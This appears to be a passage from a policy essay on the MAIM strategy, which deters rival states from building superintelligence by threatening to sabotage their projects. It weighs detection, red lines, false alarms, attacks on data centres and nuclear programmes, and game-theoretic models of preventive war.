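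Loss also fails to reflect many gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

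A rival can test any model a company releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tracks. But a rival should probably worry most about a system the company has not released. OpenAI's loss figures include an unreleased internal model, which Mowshowitz notes is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2, itself a huge leap from GPT-5.2.

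Even a clear signal can have an innocent explanation. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI neglected pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, which would produce the same sudden drop in loss as automated research. Different measures of the same company can also conflict. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss breaks its earlier trend while two capability indexes do not break theirs. A government trying to determine whether an intelligence recursion has started could therefore find support for either conclusion.

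### Where to draw the red line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The line must be one that the builder has to cross to do what the rival wants to prevent, and one that the rival can monitor and communicate clearly. MIRI considers the lack of such a line the major problem with MAIM.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. The "breakout" distance, the gap between acceptable use and a decisive advantage, might be very short, because AIs that write ordinary software could be switched to designing their successors. A builder could also advance by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

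Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an attack would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AIs were engineering the next generation on their own. Few people would dispute that, but a government would have to decide much earlier, when people and AIs are still sharing the work. The example of Anthropic, an American AI company, shows how hard this stage is to judge even from inside the company doing the research. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic would reach it when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

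In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that the company had already met it.

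METR had unusually good access, yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the central estimate as double the earlier pace, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli puts the share below half. A foreign government would have to make the same judgement with much less information. Full automation is a more distant threshold than a doubling of pace, but companies would probably approach it just as gradually.

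Drawing the line earlier, such as at the capabilities that make automated research possible, has other problems. MIRI notes that capabilities advance together, so a model intended only as a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and further training or better software around the model can add abilities after testing.

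OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants companies to use loss as a shared measure, and published OpenAI's figures for that purpose in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Under his proposal, each company would promise not to pass a given limit until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's figures but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that a limit on loss would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Such a limit would be a precise red line between states, but a rival couldn't see whether the builder had crossed it.

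MIRI would instead draw the line earlier, at activities a rival can watch, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. The aim would be to prevent anyone from building advanced AI at all, which MIRI accepts would delay some of AI's benefits. The earlier line would raise q but also lower R, the value of holding back, because the builder would have to give up more. If R fell from 40 to 25 in the example, the builder would hold back only if q were above 83 per cent. Whether the change helps depends on which effect is larger.

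### How much warning a rival would have

Arnold worries that a breakthrough could happen before a rival notices it, let alone responds. Hendrycks and Khoja answer a similar objection from the researcher David Abecassis, who thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. They say that in most projections the recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would be plenty of time to disrupt it.

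The length of the recursion matters only in comparison with the time a rival needs. Suppose it is equally likely to discover the project in any given week if it has not done so already, and discovery takes m months on average. If the project stays stoppable for T months after it crosses the line, the chance of discovery in time is

q = 1 − exp(−T/m)

The chance of discovery, q, exceeds two thirds only if the window T is more than about 1.1 times the average delay m. With an average delay of three months, the chance of discovery is 98 per cent for a 12-month window, 86 per cent for a six-month window and only about 14 per cent for a two-week window. T must exclude the time the rival spends debating the evidence and preparing an attack.

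Evidence from 2026 gives some support to a longer window. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that full automation of AI research is nearer than Davidson had thought, but that a self-accelerating explosion is "far from inevitable", since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Hendrycks and Khoja may therefore be right that the window would last months to years, though nobody has observed a recursion. If the threat fails when the recursion is fast, it offers a rival no protection in the case where the rival needs it most.

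Arnold also expects development to be spread across many laboratories, some with several sites, which would strain any intelligence service. He counts at least a dozen laboratories in the United States working on the most advanced models. He thinks detection is currently easier for China, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese firms have close ties to a state that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese firms do publish many of their models, however, which helps American analysts. If Arnold is right, q is higher for American projects than for Chinese ones, and the same threat would restrain the United States more than China.

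Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI-assisted verification for a future in which AI development is less centralised. Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say later work on verification is early but promising. They answer Arnold's wider worry about poor visibility the same way they answer Rehman, by saying that the danger comes from the race, not from MAIM.

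MIRI calls it circular to expect threats to make rivals more transparent, because a state needs a red line it can monitor before its threat is credible, and it needs the threat to obtain the monitoring. To break the circle, MIRI suggests, a state might have to threaten things other than dangerous AI projects, which would amount to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with a rough line and ordinary espionage, then refine the line as transparency improves. This is a reasonable answer only if the first stage already deters, because otherwise the builder has no reason to become more transparent.

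Openness helps the builder's competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Arnold sees the same problem with spying, since a spy who can see how far a project has progressed can probably also steal from it. He adds that a builder that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

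### False alarms and missed projects

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. False alarms can outnumber correct warnings even when monitoring is quite good, because most large projects are harmless.

Suppose there are 50 large projects and one is dangerous. Monitoring flags the dangerous one with probability 90 per cent and each harmless one with probability 5 per cent. On average it flags 0.9 dangerous projects and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged project is dangerous is

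0.9 / (0.9 + 2.45) ≈ 27 per cent

A government that attacked every flagged project would hit almost three harmless ones for each dangerous one.

It could demand stronger evidence before flagging a project, but it would then miss more of the dangerous ones. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that analysts give each project a danger score and that the scores of harmless and dangerous projects follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

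| Evidence required | Chance of flagging the dangerous project | Chance of flagging each harmless one | Harmless projects flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 98% | 20% | 9.8 | 9% |
| Moderate (as above) | 90% | 5% | 2.45 | 27% |
| Strong | 73% | 1% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Very strong | 43% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 90% |

The very strong standard almost eliminates needless attacks, but it gives a 43 per cent chance of detection, well below the two thirds needed to deter the builder in the earlier example. The strong standard just meets that threshold, provided the rival also acts in time.

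Doubt also changes which attack is worth making. In the earlier example, when escalation carried a penalty of 500, an overt cyberattack was the rival's best choice against a project known to be dangerous. If the project is only 27 per cent likely to be dangerous, the cyberattack gains the rival almost nothing and the physical attack loses it about 110. Covert sabotage becomes the best choice because it still gains about 3, but it was too weak to deter the builder. When the evidence is weaker than this, even covert sabotage leaves the rival worse off.

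If the rival government were more frightened and put its loss from a disaster at 10,000 instead of 1,000, a cyberattack would be worthwhile even on weak evidence, and the rival would attack about ten harmless projects. As Arnold argues, states that see a missed warning as a threat to their existence will be tempted to act on poor information.

A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. Suppose analysts check each flagged project again with the same error rates, and the errors in the two checks are independent. A project flagged both times is 87 per cent likely to be dangerous, while the chance of catching a dangerous project falls only from 90 to 81 per cent. But two checks that both rely on the size of the building will tend to make the same mistakes. Any second check also takes time.

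No technical expert can say how many false alarms are acceptable. Daley recalls the early 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests.

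### Noticing that a rival has stopped

Monitoring has to reveal when a state has stopped a dangerous project as well as when it is pursuing one, since a state that stops gains little if its rival doesn't notice and keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in *Racing to Ruin*. They developed their model with firms in mind but suggest that it may also apply to the United States and China.

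In the model, a race can sustain itself forever if firms are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops does so permanently. Until its rival notices, the firm falls behind and the race can still end in disaster.

In one numerical example, a continuing race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. Racing for ever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units to arrive on average. With a 15-unit average delay, the rival has only about a 6 per cent chance of learning of the stop before the disaster. Stopping is still as good as racing on, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as continuing the race. So if both firms are sure that the other is rational, fairly poor monitoring is enough to rule out an endless race.

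Distrust makes the problem much harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the following results:

- If news takes three units of time on average, two rational firms may both stop at once, though they may also race for ever.
- If it takes one unit, they always race for ever.
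- If it takes half a unit, racing for ever is no longer certain. Even with instant news, however, the chance of it could be as high as about 32 per cent.

Faster news does harm at first because it gives each firm a reason to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Once news is fast enough, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will see the stop and follow before much damage is done.

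The model contains no sabotage, so it can't be used to judge whether MAIM would work. Restraint still needs to be visible under MAIM, because a state that holds back under threat wants its rival to hold back too. A government can show that one data centre is idle more easily than it can show that it has no others. States may be less tempted to wait for confirmation under MAIM, since a state that keeps racing while it waits could be attacked. But these states can restart their projects, and a sabotaged state may trust its rival even less than the firms in the example trust each other.

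### Whether a vague red line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a severe response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid with one. Laws also use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. They accept, however, that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work.

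Both comparisons are weaker than they look. A blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas METR and Anthropic could examine the same records and still be unsure how far AI had automated Anthropic's research. A court can decide between two people who disagree about what is reasonable, but two rival states have no such court, so the one that attacks is enforcing its own interpretation.

Still, a vague line can deter, and may even keep a builder further from danger than a clear one. Suppose a project has ten stages, each worth 10 to the builder, and crossing the line brings an attack that destroys all the builder's gains and inflicts a further loss of 20. If the builder knows the line is at stage 6, it stops just short of 6. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 8, it does best to stop at 4. The rival gets a wider margin of safety, and the builder gives up,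 on average, two stages of progress that the rival would have tolerated.

This works only if the builder expects a response. If the rival attacks only half the time after the builder crosses the line, the builder does best to continue to stage 5 and accept some risk. The builder may then be tempted to go further each time the rival doesn't respond, which is the salami slicing that worries MIRI.

The builder also has to guess the range correctly. If it believes the line is between 6 and 10 when the rival has chosen a point between 4 and 8, it will go to stage 6 and have an even chance of being attacked while it thinks it is complying. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks between governments to prevent such misunderstandings. If talks fail, they expect the builder to learn from the first mild attacks that it has crossed a line, but a builder that believed it was complying could easily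 take them for unprovoked aggression.

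## Whether an attack would stop the project

A rival that detects a dangerous project in time still has to be able to stop it. In the earlier example, if the chance that the rival detects the project and the chance that it is willing to attack are both 0.9, the builder holds back only if it thinks an attack has more than a 54 per cent chance of working. The example assumes an attack either ends the project or fails. Real attacks would more often delay the project, so the builder also has to consider how long the delay would last.

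### What a delay is worth

Suppose the builder would finish its project in month 12, and an attack delays it by three months. The effect depends on how far behind the rival is.

| | Lead of two months | Lead of two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builder finishes if nobody attacks | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Rival finishes | Month 14 | Month 36 |
| Builder finishes after an attack | Month 15 | Month 15 |
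| Who is first after the attack | Rival, by one month | Builder, by 21 months |

An attack that delays the leading project by three months changes who finishes first if the lead is two months, but matters very little if the lead is two years. Even in the close race, the rival's gain may be temporary, because the builder can regain its two-month lead by retaliating with a three-month delay. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, so a three-month delay would have halved the American lead.

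Neither side knows in advance how long a delay will last. Suppose an attack does its intended damage 80 per cent of the time, and the resulting delay averages m months, with many short delays and a few long ones. The chance that the attack costs the builder a lead of ℓ months is then

d = 0.8 × exp(−ℓ/m)

If the lead is two months and the average delay is three months, d is 41 per cent, and the builder in the earlier example goes ahead. The builder holds back only if the average delay is longer than about five months. If the lead is two years, that threshold rises to about five years.

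This calculation assumes that the rival has a project that can overtake the builder's. But under the bargain that makes MAIM attractive, the rival would be holding back too. Nobody would then overtake the builder during a three-month delay, and its project would just finish three months later. The rival would have to keep attacking for as long as it wanted the project stopped.

Stopping a project permanently depends mostly on repeating the attack. If a rival could cause a three-month delay every three months, the project would never finish. But if the builder learned from each attack, so that each one caused half the delay of the last, the total delay would never exceed six months (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on). A long series of attacks also gives the builder many chances to retaliate.

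### Copies, spare capacity and new chips

Developers save copies of a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) throughout training. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and a fire destroys the data centre on day 80. If the developer has a copy from day 77 stored elsewhere, it loses three days of training, plus the time needed to find other chips.

Hidden damage can delay a project more than a fire. If a fault enters a training run on day 30 and nobody notices until day 80, every copy of the model saved in between may contain it. The developer has to work out when the fault began and go back 50 days. Delaney points out that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely say that it had. Either might stop the United States from trusting its own models with military work. A false claim would be easy for China to make, though the United States might not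 believe it.

Chips can't be copied, and how quickly a developer recovers from losing them depends mainly on whether new ones keep arriving. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's model of three laboratories, and an attack destroys a share f of it. If deliveries continue as planned, a project that needs X times the present computing power is late by

6 × log₂(1 + f/X) months

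If the attack also cuts all future deliveries by the same share f, the delay is 6 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months, no matter how much the project needs.

| Chips destroyed | New deliveries | Delay if the project needs today's computing power | Delay if it needs four times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | As planned | 3.5 months | 1.0 month |
| 90% | As planned | 5.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 50% | Cut by 50% | 6 months | 6 months |
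| 90% | Cut by 90% | 20 months | 20 months |

When growth is this fast, today's chips are a small fraction of those that will exist in a year or two. Destroying all of today's chips would delay the developer by six months at most. These figures exclude the time needed to build new halls and connect them to power, which could easily be longer than the delays in the first two rows.

Cutting off the supply of new chips has a larger effect, but it works slowly, and it won't stop a developer that already has all the chips it needs to finish. A rival therefore has to cut off the supply early, when the evidence that the project is dangerous is weakest. If it waits for good evidence, it has to attack the data centres instead.

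Builders can also prepare for an attack:

- Redundancy means keeping spare equipment that can take over when something fails. It protects well against accidents, which rarely hit two places at once, and less well against an attacker who chooses to hit both.
- Dispersal spreads the work over many sites. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so distance slows them down, and dispersal costs the builder some speed even if nobody attacks.
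- Hardening makes each site more difficult to damage, for instance by putting it underground or by tightening control over who can reach its computers.

A fourth protection is to keep copies of the weights hidden from attackers. These preserve what the builder has achieved so far but don't provide the computing power to go further.

### Why critics expect sabotage to fail

In an article written soon after the MAIM proposal, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, certainty about who attacked, and a very high chance that retaliation succeeds. They think MAIM lacks four of the seven and consider the other three doubtful, including whether an attack would work.

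Wildeford and Delaney argue that cyberattacks alone might not stop AI development, and that a state could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. Training across several sites and progress in algorithms both make AI less dependent on any one building. A sufficiently motivated military project could go underground. Wildeford and Delaney present most of these as possibilities and don't estimate how long any of the responses would take.

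Their argument has a further step, which I think is the most damaging one for MAIM: a rival that doubts its attack would work has less reason to launch it. <br>

In the earlier table, a physical attack costs the rival 20 to carry out and brings a 30 per cent chance of escalation. If escalation would cost 500, the attack is worth making only if it works more than about 61 per cent of the time. Below that, a rational rival doesn't attack, so the builder has no reason to fear the threat. A low d therefore weakens deterrence by reducing both the damage the builder expects and the rival's willingness to attack.

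People sometimes credit the two researchers jointly with a probability that MAIM will work, but their article contains no such number. The estimate comes from Delaney's later essay, which multiplies three conditional probabilities:

- 70 per cent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence
- 60 per cent that, in that case, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months
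- 60 per cent that, if both of those hold, the United States will back down

The product, about 25 per cent, is the chance that the six-month delay happens and the United States also gives way. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but by his own definitions that delay already happens at the second step, and the chance of reaching that step is 42 per cent. Both figures are one researcher's judgement, and the 60 per cent at the second step combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to do damage, so we can learn little about d alone from either figure.

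In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, a claim he first made with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. He adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could block the strike, so the chance that an attack works may fall to zero just when the rival most wants to attack.

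Whether a rival would need to hit hundreds of targets depends on what it wants to achieve. Suppose the leading project uses a fifth of its country's computing power, all of it at a handful of sites. Destroying those sites would stop the project that day. But the government could then restore the project to its original size by giving it a quarter of the country's remaining computing power. To prevent this, the rival would also have to hit much of the rest of the industry, in which case the RAND estimate looks about right. The estimate is less convincing if the rival only needs to delay the project by a few months in a close race.

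Hendrycks and Khoja can answer such doubts by pointing out that data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, that lax security invites cyberattacks, and that protection is expensive. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their point about cyberattacks partly answers RAND, because a cyberattack can reach a site that no missile can. Even if no attack would succeed, a builder that spends a year fortifying itself loses some of its lead.

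However, these claims are all about the near term. Delaney agrees that computing power is currently concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage, and the dispute is mainly about how long that will last. Several groups are trying to make sabotage harder. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the field's top priority. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, partly to deter conflict. If governments follow this advice, d will fall, and MAIM's rule against hardening will have failed.

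### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked each other's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, with bombs, commandos and computer code.

| Target | Attack | Effect on the programme | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German heavy-water production in occupied Norway, 1943–44 | Commando raid, bombing, sinking of a ferry | Output resumed within months of the raid and ended after the bombing | Repaired the plant, then tried to ship the remaining stock to Germany |
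| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air strike | The reactor never operated | Began a secret weapons programme using a different method |
| Reactor at al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israeli air strike | No known reconstruction | Cleared the site |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet, a computer worm | About 1,000 centrifuges lost, but total output kept growing | Replaced the machines |
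| Iranian enrichment plants, 2025–26 | Israeli and American air strikes | No known repairs by October 2026 | Kept inspectors away from the bombed sites |

The Norwegian case is the closest example of an attack stopping a project. German scientists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor, and the Vemork plant was by far their best source. The Allies still needed several attacks over about a year, and an earlier attempt to land troops by glider had ended in disaster. Germany never got a reactor working. But the German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, so the raids may have delayed a research reactor more than a weapon.

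Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the standard warning about how a target might respond. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the strike led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The strike did force Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later, despite much inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The programme ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Syria is not known to have tried again after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, although it was in a civil war from 2011. These similar attacks had very different results, mostly because the two governments wanted to do different things afterwards.

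Stuxnet is more relevant to the lower steps of the escalation ladder. The worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges while hiding the cause from the operators. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that the operation required resources few states have and produced only a temporary effect. The attackers also had to limit the damage, because breaking all the centrifuges at once would have exposed them. Covert sabotage of an AI project would involve the same tradeoff between secrecy and damage.

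The strikes on Iran show how hard it is to judge the effect of even a large attack. Days after the American bombing in June 2025, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early US intelligence assessment that it had set Iran's nuclear programme back only a few months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the Pentagon estimated the setback at one to two years and Israel's atomic energy commission at "many years". Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could resume enrichment within months.

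Sixteen months later, Grossi told the UN Security Council that he had no evidence of repairs at the damaged sites, the Free Press Journal reported in *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But attackers hit Iranian nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Nobody can tell how long the effects of the first strikes alone would have lasted, so the lack of evidence of repairs doesn't establish that the more optimistic estimates were right.

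The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran has not let IAEA inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the Israeli strikes began. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In the builder's condition, a successful attack can therefore lower q, the chance of detecting the project next time.

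*Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates the time Iran would need to rebuild its programme from the time it would need to make a weapon. Iran had already enriched 440.9 kilograms of uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. If that stock survived, Iran could perhaps make a bomb without replacing everything it lost. An AI developer that lost its data centres but still had its saved weights would be in a similar position.

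In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a general pattern across attacks on nuclear facilities in war and peace, and found that some delayed the target's programme. Such comparisons provide limited evidence because there are few cases, and governments presumably attacked where they thought an attack would work. Researchers also cannot observe how fast each programme would have moved without an attack.

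### The data centres hit in 2026

The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 provide the first evidence of how long such sites take to recover. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third site, in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

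Cloud companies divide each region into zones, physically separate data centres that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time. The usual recovery plans failed because they were designed for a fire or a power cut in one zone.

The software recovered much better than the buildings. In September, about six months after the strikes, AWS said that most customers were operating again in other regions, using backups or data they had managed to copy. But it could not restore the data held only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS was still replacing the equipment and gave no date for restoring service.

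A few drones put some data centres out of action for at least six months, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that such sites are vulnerable. That outage is also longer than the average delay of about five months that would deter a builder with a two-month lead. But the war still endangered repair crews, and Amazon may have had little reason to rebuild quickly within range of Iranian drones. A government rebuilding its most important AI project at home would probably move faster.

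The customers' recovery is good evidence that backups work, but weaker evidence that an AI project could move. A bank's website needs little computing power, and another region can easily supply it. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, and few places have that many idle. One executive quoted by Haranas stresses that computing capacity is scarce. A government could free some by taking it from other users, though this would harm those users.

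Amazon's losses were also small compared with the $220 billion it has committed to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. A large AI company is already building its next data centre, whereas a country with a nuclear programme under sanctions has to smuggle in replacement equipment or make its own.

The Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That doesn't show they can build one large enough to train an advanced model, and Hendrycks and Khoja may still be right about heat and size. But the Emirates' interest suggests that governments respond to attacks on data centres by hardening them, which states are supposed to avoid under MAIM.

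### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Like nuclear programmes, the largest AI projects depend on a few large, expensive and visible sites full of specialised equipment, and on suppliers that are difficult to replace. The attacks on Vemork and Osirak had an effect because each programme depended so heavily on one plant. An attacker has a similar opportunity as long as a single training run still needs one enormous data centre, or a few close together.

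An AI project's products are harder to destroy than Iran's enriched uranium. The uranium weighs hundreds of kilograms, and every kilogram took months of work to produce. Model weights can be copied in seconds or hours, and bombing one copy does nothing to the others. Research findings are even harder to destroy, because the researchers also remember them. An attack can therefore slow an AI project's next step but can hardly undo the work already done.

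Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A reader commenting on their article suggests counting theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states without destroying anything. A rival might well prefer theft if it fears falling behind, but if it fears losing control of AI, theft would worsen the problem because two states would then have the dangerous system.

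None of the governments attacked in the historical cases could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States could attack Iran again within nine months, and the Allies, already at war with Germany, could keep attacking in Norway. A state that attacked American or Chinese data centres could not count on a second attempt, so it would have to achieve much more with the first.

In one respect, the comparison with Iran understates what an attack could do. A two-year delay was a modest setback for a nuclear programme that had lasted for decades, but it is several times the lead in AI that Wildeford and Delaney attributed to the United States. An attack that would count as a failure against a nuclear programme could therefore decide a close AI race, at least until the victim retaliated with a similar attack.

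An attack is more likely to stop a smaller state's project. MIRI recalls that in 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A country outside such an agreement would probably have few data centres. If the members included the makers of advanced chips, it would also struggle to replace any it lost. The United States and China have many data centres and far more ways to replace them.

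## How the threat of sabotage could lead to war

War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could both gain by settling on those terms without fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a state with an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour. A deal that gives it roughly 80 per cent of whatever they dispute leaves both better off than a war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, offers two main reasons why rational governments fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so they can't agree on how a war would end. Or one of them may later have reason to break any bargain they reach.

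Both problems can arise over AI. A state may fight because it expects to become permanently inferior, fears that its rival will strike first, or misreads a malfunction as an attack. Retaliation for a small act of sabotage may also escalate into war.

### Expecting to fall behind for good

Suppose two states dispute benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. If they fought now, the declining state would win everything with probability p = 0.6. In a year, when the rising state has finished its AI, that probability will be p′ = 0.2. A war costs each side c = 10.

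Fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the declining state. To buy peace, the rising state could give up all of this year's 10 and promise a generous share of the other 90. But next year it could get 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 by fighting, so it won't keep any promise that leaves it with less. The declining state can therefore expect at most 100 − 62 = 38 from peace, and it fights. In general, it fights if

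pB − c > B − [(1 − p′)(B − b) − c]

where B is the value of all ten years and b the value of this year. With these numbers, there is a war whenever it would cost each side less than 16.

War can start even if neither state is malicious or badly informed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that after a large and rapid enough shift in power, the state that has grown stronger will want to break its earlier promises. The other state foresees this, so it attacks while it is still strong enough.

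AI could shift power more than any earlier technology, but a war between nuclear states could be far more destructive. If war brought a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange that cost each side 1,000, c would rise from 10 to 110 and the declining state would accept 38. However, the declining state will tolerate a higher cost when more is at stake. If B were ten times as large because the government's survival was at risk, the state would fight at any cost below 160. The outcome depends on how leaders weigh their own survival against the risk of nuclear war, which is hard to know in advance.

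A strike on data centres might stop the same decline with smaller losses. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this theory, at the time, did not explain how fighting solves the problem that led to the fighting. A strike that only delays the rising state's AI leaves the attacker facing the same choice again.

### Attacks on a rival's weapons programme

In the example, the shift in power happens unless somebody stops it. But a state chooses whether to build a weapon, and fear of an attack can dissuade it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails if the rival can see any build-up, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from building. If the state can build in secret, it is tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq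 in 2003, which uncovered no active nuclear weapons programme.

They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit states that aren't building anything. Suppose, in a guessing game, that the rival has no intelligence on whether the target has a secret project. The rival loses 30 by attacking, and an attack on a real project has a 40 per cent chance of averting a loss of 280. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that a project exists is above 30/(0.4 × 280), or 27 per cent. In equilibrium, the target builds just often enough to keep the chance at that level, so 73 per cent of attacks hit a state with no project. If attacks work 80 per cent of the time, the target builds only 13 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent of attacks hit a state with no project.

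This model supports MAIM as long as dangerous AI needs huge, visible data centres. If new algorithms come to matter more than data centres, it predicts that states will attack rivals on suspicion.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how the risk of war changes over time. One state works towards a nuclear weapon while another imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. The observer tolerates the programme while it seems far from success, and considers war when it thinks the weapon is close. For AI, this suggests a long period of tolerance followed by a short, dangerous one. But Delaney points out that superintelligence has no clear threshold like the one between having a working bomb and not having one. The gap in capabilities matters instead, so a rival that stays close behind may never have enough reason to attack.

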